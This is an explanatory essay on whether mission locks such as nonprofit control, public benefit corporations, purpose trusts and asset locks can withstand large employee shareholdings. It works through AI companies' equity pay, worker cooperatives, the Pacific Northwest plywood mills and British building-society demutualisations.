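# Can mission-locked companies survive large employee shareholdings?

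## Mission locks, employee equity and how one presses on the other

A mission lock is a legal arrangement meant to stop owners or managers from abandoning a company's stated purpose in pursuit of profit. Founders have used mission locks for more than a century, at organizations including breweries, newspapers, drug makers and savings societies. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have two of the newest. Both companies say they exist to develop artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity, and both pay their staff heavily in shares.

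A mission lock usually costs somebody money. When it keeps a company from accepting a higher offer or selling a product that would betray its purpose, shareholders bear part of the cost, including employees who own shares. Unlike outside investors, employees are also needed to run the company. Cooperatives have long had this problem, and AI companies now have it with much larger sums at stake.

### Votes and money

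An ordinary share carries both control rights and cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to elect directors, amend the charter or approve a sale. Cash-flow rights are the claim to dividends, sale proceeds and any rise in share value. Many mission locks separate the two, so that the people who decide about the company's purpose would not profit from dropping it.

Suppose a firm has 100 ordinary shares, of which investors own 70 and the firm's 300 staff own 30. A foundation holds one special share, which pays nothing but lets it elect every director and veto a sale. With this lock in place, the firm is worth $1 billion. A buyer then offers $1.5 billion, on condition that the firm drops its stated purpose. Staff would collect $450 million instead of $300 million, an average of $500,000 more each. This extra money is their unlocking gain, the amount an employee or member would gain if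 the lock were removed. The foundation would gain nothing from the sale, which it can veto.

Firms separate votes from money in different ways. At Carlsberg, Novo Nordisk and the shipping group A. P. Møller Mærsk, a foundation keeps the shares with full votes while the public buys shares with limited ones, according to *What is Enterprise Foundation?*, a guide from the Center for Corporate Governance at Copenhagen Business School. At Bosch, the German engineering firm, a foundation receives the dividends and others hold the votes. Anthropic has five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026) explained in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the co-founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no claim to money, while business partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with a full claim to money and almost no vote.

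### The kinds of lock

Six arrangements cover most of the field, and companies often stack one on another.

Under nonprofit control, a nonprofit can appoint the board of an operating company. A nonprofit may earn profits but may not pay them out to the people who run it, so its directors cannot use it to enrich themselves by abandoning its mission. OpenAI has this form. In *Built to benefit everyone*, its chair, Taylor (2025), described a foundation that controls the for-profit company and owns about $130 billion of its equity.

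A profit cap limits what an investor or employee can receive, and any excess goes to the mission. With a cap of ten times the investment, someone who put in $1 million could receive at most $10 million, however large the company grew. OpenAI had a cap until its reorganisation in October 2025.

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. Delaware, the US state whose law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, has allowed PBCs since 2013, but a court there first ruled on PBC directors' duties on 29 July 2026. When directors sell control of an ordinary Delaware company, they must seek the best value for its shareholders. PBC directors cannot make that their only aim, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) reported in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues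 First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. A PBC charter therefore allows a board to reject the highest bid but does not require it to.

An industrial foundation is a foundation without owners that holds a controlling stake in an operating business. It has a charter that fixes its purpose, and the founder's gift to it is irrevocable. A public regulator or a court checks that the foundation's board follows the charter and the law. The Center for Corporate Governance notes that this supervision covers only legality, so a regulator can act against embezzlement but cannot challenge a bad business decision.

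A purpose trust exists to serve a purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so its trustees have no duty to cash out on anyone's behalf. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the one they helped draft for Anthropic, whose trustees now choose most of the company's directors. The trust behind the British retailer John Lewis is different because it has beneficiaries, the staff.

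A cooperative belongs to its members, who may be its workers, customers or suppliers and who usually have one vote each. Building societies, British lenders that belong to their savers and borrowers, are similar. In both, the same people hold the control rights and the cash-flow rights, so the members who vote on a sale may also receive the proceeds. Some cooperatives therefore add an asset lock, a rule that stops members or shareholders from taking a firm's accumulated wealth when it is sold or wound up. Without one, members may be tempted by demutualisation, which turns a member-owned society into a shareholder-owned company, usually with a payment to members.

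### How staff come to hold shares

Most employee shareholders received their equity as pay, which comes in several forms. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price the company fixes when it grants the option. Restricted stock is a share that the employee fully owns only after meeting some condition, and a restricted stock unit is a promise of such a share. A profit unit, which OpenAI used while it had a profit cap, gives a claim on future profits without making the holder an ordinary shareholder. Many older US firms use an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), in which a trustee holds company shares for staff as a retirement benefit.

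These awards commonly vest, or become the employee's to keep, in steps over about four years. Employees who leave early normally forfeit whatever has not vested. An option carries no vote until its holder exercises it, and a restricted stock unit carries none until it turns into a share, so staff can hold very valuable awards but few votes.

Anthropic shows how large employee equity can become. Its listing closed on 20 November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The prospectus listed options over about 1.77 billion shares, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and restricted stock units over another 1.03 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) multiplied these by the share price to get $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. That average shouldn't be taken as a typical holding, because the prospectus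 gives only totals. It also ignores tax and the $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. About $85 billion of the pool was in restricted stock units that had not yet met their service condition, so staff will receive that part only if they stay.

Staff of a private company have no public market in which to sell their shares, and they may owe tax on them before they can raise the cash to pay it. A tender offer eases this by giving staff an organised chance to sell shares to investors at a set price. According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold an estimated $14 billion of shares in private sales over five years. OpenAI alone held at least eight sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion.

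AI companies rely unusually heavily on this kind of pay. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, attributed to the need to keep staff whom Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google were trying to poach. The awards equalled 46.2% of the company's revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* reproduced a comparison in which the share was 14.6% at Google and averaged about 6% across 18 technology companies. Any young company with a high valuation and modest revenue will look extreme on that ratio, so the amount per employee is stronger evidence. *OpenAI Sets Record for Employee Stock Compensation*, from the US employee-ownership body NCEO, put that amount at 34 times the average for 18 other large technology companies in the years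 they went public, before adjusting for inflation.

The 110 staff of OpenAI's British arm cost £258 million in 2025, according to company accounts reported in Ingham's (2026) *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*, BriefTea's digest of a Guardian story, reports that £168 million of this was in shares and £87 million in salaries. Shares help a company keep its people. They also cost it no cash on the day it grants them, which matters to a business with very large computing bills.

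### Three routes by which staff equity can undo a lock

Employees can vote to remove a mission lock if their shares carry enough votes to reach the majority the charter requires. Cooperatives are the most exposed, since their members hold all the votes. At Anthropic, ordinary shareholders, including staff, together have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the co-founders' single share however many shares they own.

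Staff can also threaten to leave, which requires no votes. If most of a company's value lies in what its people know how to do, a board that keeps its legal powers but loses its staff controls very little. OpenAI's board faced this threat in November 2023, when most employees said they would go to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Unvested shares give staff a reason to stay unless a rival offers to replace the shares, but money from shares already sold makes it easier to leave. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Palazzolo discussed whether its newly rich staff would go (*Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*). Employees who retire on their fortunes aren't threatening the board, but their departure weakens a lock if they are the ones who cared most about the mission, or if the board gives up part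 of the mission to keep the remaining staff.

The least visible way employee equity can press on a mission lock is through managers and directors, who may come to share the staff's financial interest. Employees then don't have to vote or threaten anything, because the people in charge already want the share price to rise. Delaware law does little to prevent this. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest when weighing profit against the public benefit, unless the same holding would create a conflict in an ordinary company. Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 240 million shares each, worth some $19.9 billion apiece at the listing price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, as Fore (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. The pledge greatly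 reduces what they stand to gain personally, but it does less to reduce their interest in a high share price, because a higher price means more to give. Altman, by contrast, owned no OpenAI equity as of February 2026, so a chief executive does not necessarily share the staff's financial interest.

A controlling nonprofit can have the same financial incentive. If the foundation held 20 of the investors' shares in the 100-share firm, it would gain $100 million for good works by accepting the $1.5 billion bid, and a conscientious board might talk itself into the sale. OpenAI's foundation has a stake of this kind. Taylor presented it as a strength because the foundation will have more money for philanthropy as the company succeeds. That is true, but the stake also gives the foundation a reason to dislike any decision that would lower the value of its shares.

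The argument so far assumes that staff would rather have the money than the mission, which may be wrong. People who joined a company for its stated purpose can use their votes to protect it, or threaten to leave if the board abandons it. Anthropic has increasingly tried to hire people motivated by the work rather than the pay, according to Fore. Wealth may even help, since someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to turn down more. But as a company grows, more of its recruits are likely to come for the pay, and employees who sincerely believe in both the mission and the company will find it easy to think that whatever raises the share price also serves the mission. A hiring policy is weak evidence of how people will behave when tens of millions of dollars each are at stake, and past cases in which staff had to choose are better evidence.

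### What counts as survival

A mission lock has survived if it passes two tests. First, the legal limits that protected the company's purpose at the outset are still in force, and the same kind of body still has the power to uphold them. Second, the lock has at least once forced the company to give up money it would otherwise have taken.

Neither test is enough alone. A legal form can last for decades because nobody has offered enough money to make it worth trying to remove. A lock that once forced a real sacrifice has not survived if members later voted to remove it. If a company has several locks, each needs to be judged separately. OpenAI, for example, has kept its nonprofit control but not its profit cap.

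The test of a costly decision is harder to apply, because managers sometimes make expensive choices that they would have made without any lock, and then present them as proof of principle. The Delaware ruling of July 2026 would not count as a pass, even though the PBC form clearly mattered to the outcome. A private PBC had agreed to a financing that would take two investors from about 25% of its stock to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, and the court dismissed their claims under a provision that protects PBC directors who make informed and disinterested decisions. Simmerman and colleagues described the dispute as being over whether the directors had properly tested the market for better terms. It did not concern any sacrifice for the public benefit.

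The same test can also underrate a strong lock. A foundation with an outright majority may deter bidders so well that it never receives the offer it would have refused, which leaves no costly refusal as evidence. Anthropic, founded in 2021, has had only a few years in which its lock could have forced a costly decision. A lock with no such decision behind it is better described as untested than as failed if the company is young or nobody has seriously tried to buy it.

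## How to estimate what staff would gain by removing the lock

How hard staff push against a mission lock depends partly on how much money they would collect without it. A first estimate takes one line of arithmetic:

Gain per head = (staff share of unlocked value − staff share of locked value) ÷ number of staff

Suppose a company is worth $400 billion with its lock and $500 billion without it. Its 4,000 staff hold 20% of the shares, so their stake is worth $80 billion with the lock and $100 billion without it. Removing the lock would gain them $20 billion, or $5 million each. That is a little over three years of stock awards at OpenAI's 2025 average.

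The unlocked value is the least certain part of this estimate. A listed company has a market price with the lock in place, and a private one usually has a price from its last sale of shares, but nobody knows the price without the lock until somebody makes an offer. Until then, the best guess comes from similar companies without a lock, which will differ in other ways too. Small errors matter because the gain is the difference between two large numbers. In the example, each percentage point of premium adds $200,000 to the mean gain, so a premium of 5% instead of 25% would cut it from $5 million to $1 million. The premium could be negative if customers or recruits trust the company more because of the lock. A range is therefore safer to use than a single figure.

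The formula uses the staff's percentage stake both before and after the deal because the deal may change it. If a foundation with a veto asks for new shares in return for its consent, and this reduces the staff's stake from 20% to 18%, that stake is worth $90 billion and the mean gain halves to $2.5 million. At 16%, staff gain nothing because the foundation takes the whole $100 billion increase.

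An asset lock can produce the same result by rule instead of by bargaining. If the charter requires any increase in value from a sale to go to another body with the same purpose, staff have $80 billion either way, so they would gain no money by removing the lock.

Asset locks matter even more in cooperatives whose members own little on paper. Pérotin's *The Performance of Workers' Cooperatives* reviewed studies of British, French and Italian firms that repaid departing members only the nominal value of their shares and kept most of their capital in collective ownership. Suppose such a cooperative has $40 million of net assets and 200 members, who each paid in $1,000. A retiring member gets $1,000 back, but if the members could sell the firm and split the proceeds, each would get $200,000. Without an asset lock, the unlocking gain is therefore $199,000 per member, which in total is nearly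 the whole value of the firm. Building-society savers were in much the same position before their windfalls.

### Unequal holdings and people about to leave

A mean of $5 million is a poor guide to what the typical employee would gain. Suppose the 4,000 staff hold shares as follows, with equal holdings within each group.

| Group | People | Share of staff equity | Gain each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders and top executives | 40 | 40% | $200 million |
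| Early employees | 360 | 35% | $19.4 million |
| Everyone else | 3,600 | 25% | $1.4 million |

The median gain is $1.4 million, a bit more than a quarter of the mean. A reader can calculate only the mean from totals like those in Anthropic's prospectus.

People who plan to leave need a separate calculation. The mean employee here holds shares worth $20 million with the lock and $25 million without it. Suppose an employee with this holding has vested half of it and intends to resign next month, forfeiting the rest. If she can keep her vested shares after she leaves, unlocking is worth $2.5 million to her. If the company makes leavers sell their shares back at the locked price, she gains nothing unless the lock is removed before she leaves, so she has a reason to want it removed quickly. A buyer who wants votes could also offer sale terms that vest all unvested shares at once. She would then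 leave with $25 million instead of $10 million, a gain of $15 million, which is three times the mean employee's gain.

### When the gain is enough to carry a vote

Staff may value the mission or dislike the likely new owner, so they will vote to remove the lock only if the money outweighs what they think they would lose. Each staff member would gain *g* from removing the lock, would need *c* as compensation for losing it, and holds a share *v* of the votes. Staff will remove the lock if the *v*'s of everyone whose *g* is larger than *c* add up to at least the amendment threshold.

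Whose gain matters depends on the voting rule. Suppose only staff vote and the charter requires a two-thirds majority to remove the lock. With one vote per person, removal needs 2,667 votes. The 400 richest holders would also need 2,267 of the 3,600 people at the bottom of the table, so the gain that matters is the $1.4 million for that group. With one vote per share, the same 400 people have 75% of the votes and can remove the lock on their own.

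In most companies, outside investors also vote. If every share in the example carried the same vote, investors would hold 80% of the votes and stand to gain $80 billion, and few of them would want much compensation for the loss of the mission. Staff opinion would then hardly matter. If the charter instead gives a veto to a body that has no *g*, staff cannot vote the lock away, however much they would gain. They can still threaten to leave, and the gain that matters then is that of the people the company cannot replace. It also matters how soon they would receive the money. OpenAI's staff had a tender offer pending when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, so they could expect to sell shares soon.

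### Why a worker-run firm might shrink or sell

In a worker cooperative, only the charter or the law can stop the staff from selling. Economists have modelled worker-run firms since the 1950s, partly to understand Yugoslavia, where workers' councils oversaw socially owned enterprises, and partly to explain why such firms are rare elsewhere.

The seminal model comes from Ward's *The Firm in Illyria* (1958, reprinted 1977). *Labor-Managed Firms* (Putterman, 2006) explains that Ward assumed members share net revenue equally and choose the workforce size that gives each remaining member the most, without caring about anyone they drop. Suppose 100 members sell $10 million of goods a year and pay $4 million in fixed charges, leaving $60,000 each, and the hundredth member adds $60,000 to sales. Dropping that member would not raise the others' shares, so the firm has no reason to shrink. If prices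 then rise by 10%, sales go to $11 million, fixed charges stay the same, and each member gets $70,000. The hundredth member now adds only $66,000, so the other 99 would earn more without that person, and the firm shrinks even though demand has risen.

Real cooperatives don't seem to behave like this. In *The Behavior of Worker Cooperatives*, Craig and Pencavel (1992) tested the prediction on 41 plywood mills in Washington state, 11 of them owned by their workers, using data from even-numbered years between 1968 and 1986. They found that when the price of plywood rose by 10%, output rose by about 9% at the cooperatives and 18% at the unionised mills. Employment at the cooperatives barely changed, and members took the benefit as higher hourly pay. One plausible reason is that members who vote to expel a colleague might be expelled next.

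Ward's arithmetic still matters for a lock, because the proceeds of a sale are also divided among the members, so each receives more if there are fewer members on the day of the sale. Members may therefore be quite willing not to replace a colleague who retires, even if they would never expel one.

Writers on cooperatives use the term "degeneration" for the gradual change of a worker-owned firm into a conventional one. The idea goes back to Beatrice and Sidney Webb and to Rosa Luxemburg. *Worker Cooperatives for a Democratic Economy* (Harris and Jervis, 2024) summarises the early argument as a claim that competition and internal contradictions would force cooperatives either to become conventional businesses or to fail. In 1984, Avner Ben-Ner proposed a more exact mechanism. If a member takes home $70,000 and a hired worker with the same skills costs $50,000, the remaining members share an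 extra $20,000 a year for each departing member they replace with an employee. If this continued to its limit, one member would own the firm and employ everyone else.

According to Putterman, studies of cooperatives' life cycles have found few firms that followed this path exactly, though some members did sell to private owners and stay on as employees. Harris and Jervis judged the evidence on degeneration very mixed. They pointed to Mondragon, a large Basque cooperative group that has turned subsidiaries into cooperatives and made their employees members. A firm can therefore move back towards worker ownership while it still has members who want to.

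Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich identified a different weakness in 1970, the horizon problem. Yugoslav workers had a right to their firm's current income but no claim on its capital after they left. A machine might cost each member $1,000 and return $150 a year for ten years, when savings elsewhere earn 5%. Those returns are worth about $1,158 today to a member who will stay all ten years, so the machine is worth buying. They are worth only about $649 to a member who will leave after five, so she would rather have the cash. A firm whose members are mostly near retirement may therefore turn down investments that would pay for themselves.

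The same members have the most to gain from a sale, because a buyer pays now for income that would arrive after they had gone. Letting members sell their shares at full value when they leave gives them good reason to invest, but it also gives them something valuable to sell. An asset lock removes the reward for selling but brings back the horizon problem. Putterman described a compromise in which the firm gives leavers a severance payment based on their past contributions to its capital. This would repay a member for the machine without giving them a share in the price of the whole company.

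Henry Hansmann argued that workers find it harder than investors to agree on how to run a firm. Investors mostly want their shares to be worth more, whereas workers want different mixtures of pay, job security and pleasant conditions. He therefore expected worker ownership to do best where the owners do similar work and have similar standing, as Pencavel (2018) noted in *Worker Cooperatives*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. Many firms cannot meet that condition, and Hansmann (1998) concluded in *Employee Ownership Of Firms* that other forms of ownership typically have the advantage in those cases. An AI company with highly paid researchers, sales staff and administrators looks like a poor candidate for government by its employees. Those employees could still threaten a lock, because it is much easier to agree on a sale than on how to run a company, since people who disagree about research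 priorities and pay scales can all compare two sums of money.

### The plywood cooperatives

The Pacific Northwest mills are a useful test of these ideas because their members held the votes and could sell both the firm and their own shares. Pencavel described mills where every member earned the same hourly wage and usually owned one share. Members elected the board from among themselves. Most jobs were semi-skilled and people moved between them, so the mills met Hansmann's condition about as well as any factory could. In the 1950s they made between a fifth and a quarter of the region's softwood plywood, when the region made nearly all of America's.

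Shares could become very valuable. Olympia Veneer, the first of the cooperatives, sold its shares for $500 each in 1921. *Plywood in Retrospect* (Perkins, 1969), which drew on the company's minute books, reports that by 1941 a share was worth an estimated $22,000 or more and each of the seventy-odd holders had eight, or about $176,000 a person. *Participation and Productivity* (Craig and Pencavel, 1995) reports that some of the most profitable mills advertised shares at more than $80,000 in the 1980s, though prices at others were far lower.

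Even so, Craig and Pencavel found in their 1992 paper that membership was extremely profitable, which means that a new member paid much less for a share than the job and its income were worth. They thought the most likely explanation was the difficulty of raising capital. A recruit had to put most or all of his savings into the firm that also paid his wages, and the mills tried to keep the price affordable for working households.

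A corporation with plenty of capital could therefore outbid any recruit even if it would run the mill no better, and it might well run it worse. Pencavel estimated that, with the inputs the cooperatives used, their way of working produced about 6% more plywood than that of non-union mills and 12% more than that of unionised ones. When one cooperative became a conventional firm, the number of supervisors quadrupled. So a lock can come under pressure from a buyer with more capital even when there is no commercial case against the mission.

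The other consequence is that a share's market price can be the wrong figure for its locked value. Suppose a share trades at $80,000 and a corporation offers $120,000, an apparent gain of $40,000. A younger member who expects extra earnings and an eventual resale together worth $130,000 in today's money would lose $10,000 by selling. A member who retires next month could otherwise only sell the share for $80,000, so he would gain the full $40,000 and have good reason to vote differently from the younger member, even though their shares are identical.

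Olympia's history fits both of these patterns and much of Ben-Ner's. The original by-laws required every employee to be a shareholder. Within a year, some of the roughly 120 founding members wanted their money back, so the company bought their shares and began hiring non-members to replace them. This continued for three decades as the business grew from one mill to several. The first buyouts were meant to let unhappy members leave, not to exploit hired labour, but the remaining members still profited. At Christmas 1936 they voted themselves a dividend of nearly $250,000. When U.S. Plywood offered to buy the business in 1955, the 69 remaining stockholders accepted. If they held equal stakes, each received about 74% more than if 120 people had shared the price. Perkins suggested that they were perhaps weary after years of struggle. They had also been in the business for more than thirty years,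 so many must have had short horizons.

Most of the later cooperatives did not go so far. Nearly all hired some non-members, but these were normally a minority, and included people saving up for a share as well as electricians and maintenance workers. Craig and Pencavel saw signs of a drift towards degeneration from the late 1950s in their irregular membership figures, but said they could not be confident of it. Some mills became conventional firms because they were in financial trouble, and others because their owners could make a great deal of money by converting. Olympia is the classic case of the second kind. According to the later introduction to *America's Worker-Owned Plywood Firms* (1974), larger companies absorbed some of the 18 cooperatives that existed that year, and several others closed when their owners reached retirement age.

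Yet seven of Washington's thirteen plywood mills were still cooperatives in 1990, and Craig and Pencavel found no material difference in failure rates between cooperatives and conventional mills. A large gain from unlocking and a free vote were evidently not enough to make every membership sell. It is harder to know how many of them turned down a good offer. Log prices rose, production moved to the South and profit margins in the region shrank, so buyers probably had less and less reason to make good offers.

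### Evidence that worker-run firms last

If worker-run firms mostly closed for commercial reasons, what staff would gain by removing the lock would hardly matter. The best test is Burdín (2013), *Are Worker-Managed Firms Really More Likely to Fail?*, which used monthly social security records to follow 29,125 firms that opened in Uruguay between 1997 and 2009. Of these, 223 were worker-managed, meaning cooperatives that started with no more than one hired employee for every five members.

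Over the period, 40% of the worker-managed firms closed, against 53% of the others. Because the two groups differed in size, industry and tax treatment, Burdín left out firms with fewer than six workers and controlled for starting size, wages, industry, year of entry and payroll tax. With these adjustments, the hazard of dissolution, which is the rate at which firms still open at a given age close, was 29% lower for worker-managed firms. It was lower in both the slump of 1999–2002 and the boom of 2004–2007, which counts against the idea that members kept failing firms open because they could find no other work. Steadier employment accounted for about a third of the difference.

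The advantage came from services, where the hazard was 46% lower. Burdín found no significant difference in manufacturing or transport, so the result is a weak guide to businesses that need a lot of capital. He also could not rule out that unusually motivated people choose to work in cooperatives.

The study has a more serious limitation for anyone judging a lock, which is that Burdín counted only closures as failures, so a cooperative that filled up with hired staff still counted as a survivor. The result held when he dropped firms whose hired staff averaged more than 20% of membership over their lives. But members owned individual shares in fewer than a tenth of Uruguay's worker-managed firms, and takeovers in the country appear to have been rare, so it's unlikely that many of these firms had a lucrative offer to refuse. Uruguayan law also discourages Ben-Ner's mechanism by removing tax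 advantages from cooperatives that rely too heavily on permanent hired staff. Burdín's evidence gives good reason to think that staff control need not ruin a business, but little indication of what members do when a rich buyer makes an offer.

Pérotin reported that some worker cooperatives founded in the late nineteenth century are still trading, so several generations of members could have considered what the firm would sell for. But they had a financial temptation to resist only if they could legally have kept the proceeds of a sale.

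## Who receives the money if the firm is sold

Under an asset lock, the 200 members of the $40 million cooperative from the previous section could share out part of each year's profit, and the rest would go into a collective reserve that belongs to no individual. A member who left would collect the $1,000 she paid in and any profit the firm had credited to her by name, but no part of the reserve. If the members sold the firm or wound it up, they would pay its debts, return everyone's $1,000 and hand the remaining $39.8 million to a charity or another cooperative.

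The rule that sale proceeds go to a charity does the most to remove the owners' financial gain from ending the mission lock. Without it, the owners keep the sale price, as the staff of the US brewer New Belgium did. But the rule does little if members can take the reserve in other ways. If members could vote themselves a $39 million dividend, or pay departing members a share of the reserve, they could do so before a sale and leave the charity with almost nothing.

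### How British savers got at the reserves

Until 1986, British building societies worked under something close to an asset lock. Savers could withdraw their deposits at any time, but they had no easy way to reach the reserves, which had grown to a reported £16 billion by the mid-1990s. To wind up a healthy society, three-quarters of its members, holding at least two-thirds of the shares, had to sign an instrument of dissolution. Otherwise, they needed a three-quarters vote at a special meeting, followed by a court-supervised winding-up. Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001), in *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, judged the members' claim on the surplus almost wholly theoretical. The societies' trade association helped pay for the study, which is a reason for caution where it defends the mutual form.

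The Building Societies Act 1986 made the claim real by allowing a society to transfer its business to a newly formed company. This needed the approval of a simple majority of voting borrowers and three-quarters of voting savers, with at least 20% of eligible savers voting. Support from 15% of eligible savers could therefore be enough to meet the savers' threshold. The test was stricter if the buyer was an existing company, as The Lawyer's *Investors cash in on demutualisation fever* explained. Few people expected more than a handful of societies to use the procedure.

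Parliament foresaw that people might join a society just to profit from its conversion. The Act therefore allowed only people who had been members for two years to receive priority rights to shares in the new company. Abbey National, then the second-largest society, wanted to give free shares to all its members, so it brought a test case before converting in 1989. The judge found the provision "very obscure". He held that a society would break it only if it favoured newcomers over other people to whom the transfer document offered shares. A society could favour newcomers over the general public, so it could give free shares to people who had joined a few months earlier.

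Abbey National gave 5 million members 100 free shares each, worth 130p apiece, according to The Independent. That came to £130 a member and £650 million in all. Members who kept their shares for ten years had a holding worth more than £1,200. By the late 1990s, savers at some societies expected windfalls of around £2,000, and the press called people who opened accounts in the hope of one "carpetbaggers". *Customers win banking battle*, in the South China Morning Post, described them putting £1,000 or more into every society that looked likely to convert, though Cook and colleagues noted that many invested only the £100 minimum. A £2,000 windfall would be twenty times that minimum deposit, which the saver could also take back.

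Every conversion before 1999 had the support of the society's board, so carpetbaggers did not start the rush. Managers had their own reasons to want conversion. When Lloyds Bank took over the Cheltenham & Gloucester in 1995, the society's chief executive stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary. Conversion also protected a board from hostile takeover for five years. Mike Blackburn, a senior manager at the Halifax, the largest society, thought most of the case for converting was too obscure for members. "The single argument that will convince them is the release-of-value argument," he said. The Halifax converted in 1997, as did the Alliance & Leicester, the Woolwich and Northern Rock. The conversions that began in 1995 took two-thirds of the sector's 1994 assets out of mutual ownership.

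Bradford & Bingley shows that a high voting threshold does little to protect a building society if its board will not rely on it. In April 1999 its members voted 62% in favour of conversion, against the board's advice. The law by then required 75% of savers on a 50% turnout, and 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to stay mutual. The board started the conversion anyway. Members had expected about £2,000 each when they voted, but the average allotment was worth £610 at the end of the first day of trading in December 2000.

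Borrowers had good reason to object. A building society has no outside shareholders to pay, so it can charge less for mortgages or pay more on savings. Cook and colleagues cited a parliamentary committee's finding that higher interest margins outweighed the windfall for a typical mortgage payer after about four years. Savers with very little in their accounts gained most clearly, because they collected the same kind of windfall and lost almost nothing from worse rates.

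Several of the largest converted building societies later became part of larger banks. The Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies* records that Barclays took over the Woolwich in October 2000 and Santander acquired the Alliance & Leicester in October 2008. The Halifax merged with the Bank of Scotland in 2001 to form HBOS, which Lloyds agreed to take over in September 2008, during the financial crisis. Abbey National is also now part of Santander, as Economics Help noted. Britannia, whose members had voted against conversion, also lost its independence when it became part of Co-operative Financial Services in 2009, but that merger did not take its reserves out of the cooperative movement.

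### How Nationwide took the windfall away from newcomers

In July 1997 five candidates who wanted Nationwide to convert stood for election to its board and lost. The Independent reported that they received about 350,000 votes each, against an average of 950,000 for the society's own candidates. Despite this result, the board then changed the terms on which people joined.

Since 3 November 1997, most new members of Nationwide have had to sign away any conversion benefits to a charity, the Nationwide Foundation. The scheme covers both takeovers and stock market flotations. Under Nationwide's *Charitable assignment*, people who were members on 2 November 1997 and have remained members since are exempt. According to the Nationwide Foundation's *Charitable Assignment*, the society wanted to stop the disruption caused by people seeking a quick gain. Either the society or the charity is meant to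 be able to enforce the agreement without the other, so a future board that wanted to convert could not simply waive it.

In 1998, rebel members forced a resolution in favour of flotation on to the agenda of the annual meeting. Members rejected it by 50.8% to 49.2%, giving up windfalls of around £2,000 each, according to The Irish Times' *Nationwide members back board and remain a mutual*. The charity scheme explains little of this result, because it was less than a year old and the great majority of members still had the full windfall to gain. A rebel win would have fallen far short of the three-quarters of savers that a conversion required, but it could still have led the board to convert, as Bradford & Bingley's board gave way the following year to a vote that also fell short.

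The scheme affects later votes by reducing the share of members who would gain from a conversion. Suppose a society has a million savers, each of whom would receive £2,000 if it converted. Every year 5% of the remaining original members leave, and newcomers who have signed away the windfall replace them. After six years, only about 74% of the savers would still gain. If they all voted to convert and all the newcomers voted against, they would just miss a three-quarters majority. After fourteen years, they would be a minority.

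Real members divide less neatly, as the 1998 result showed. Suppose 49% of the original members favour conversion but only 20% of newcomers do, because they would lose the better rates and get no money in exchange. Support then falls from 49% to about 41% in six years, even if nobody changes their mind.

Giving the newcomers' windfalls to a charity also keeps each original member's windfall at £2,000. If the society had merely excluded newcomers from any payout, a shrinking number of original members would have divided the same £2 billion. After fourteen years each of them would stand to receive about £4,100, and they would have more reason to sell every year, as the dwindling shareholders at Olympia Veneer did.

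The scheme has two awkward features. Long-standing members lose their exemption if they leave, so some will keep an account open just to preserve it, which slows the process down. The charity would also receive an enormous sum if the society converted. It cannot bring about a conversion by itself, because the society's savers and borrowers vote on that, but anyone copying the scheme should make sure that whoever receives the money has no say in the sale.

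Nationwide is still a mutual. ShareSoc's *Nationwide's AGM* (2026) reported that it had 9 million members eligible to vote that year, and that its annual meeting included a board candidate nominated by members for the first time since 2005. It is hard to say how much the charity scheme helped keep Nationwide mutual, because the Building Societies Act 1997 also changed the voting requirements and let societies demand more signatures before members could put a resolution on the agenda, and many other societies adopted charity schemes at about the same time. In 2001, Cook and colleagues thought such defences might have worked to some extent, but doubted that the remaining societies were safe without new legislation. At Nationwide, at least, the defences have lasted better than they expected.

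A company could apply the same idea to shares it grants after a set date, with any premium from removing the lock going to charity. Staff usually turn over faster than savers, so the effect should come sooner, but only if each person has one vote. If votes are tied to shares, a few early employees could keep both their gain and most of the voting power for decades.

### Locks in law and locks in bylaws

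Nationwide's scheme is an agreement between a society and its members, whereas in Italy the law sets the lock. Emmolo explained in *Legal Framework Analysis* that a cooperative must put 30% of each year's profit into a legal reserve, however large the reserve already is, and pay another 3% into funds that develop new cooperatives. The main class of cooperatives, those that deal mostly with their own members, must also have statutes that forbid members to share out the reserves while the firm exists. On liquidation, members get back their share capital and any dividends due, and the rest goes to the development funds. Dividends on members' capital may not exceed the interest on postal savings bonds by more than 2.5 percentage points.

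In return, the state taxes these firms lightly. An ordinary cooperative pays no tax on 57% of the profit it places in indivisible reserves, and a social cooperative pays none on 97%. Every two years, inspectors from the cooperative associations or the state check that each firm is a genuine cooperative. Members can delete the restrictions from the statutes and give up the firm's privileged status, but the Civil Code then requires the firm to draw up a special balance sheet and assign its existing wealth to indivisible reserves. Members can therefore free future profits from the restrictions, but they can't distribute past ones. This is probably the most useful detail in the Italian system for anyone designing a mission lock, since accumulated wealth is usually what tempts members to vote for a change.

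Britain has a lighter version for community interest companies, a legal form for social enterprises. When one closes, shareholders can recover what they paid for their shares, and any surplus goes to another organisation with an asset lock. The company can become a charity but not an ordinary company, so its members have no equivalent of the 1986 procedure.

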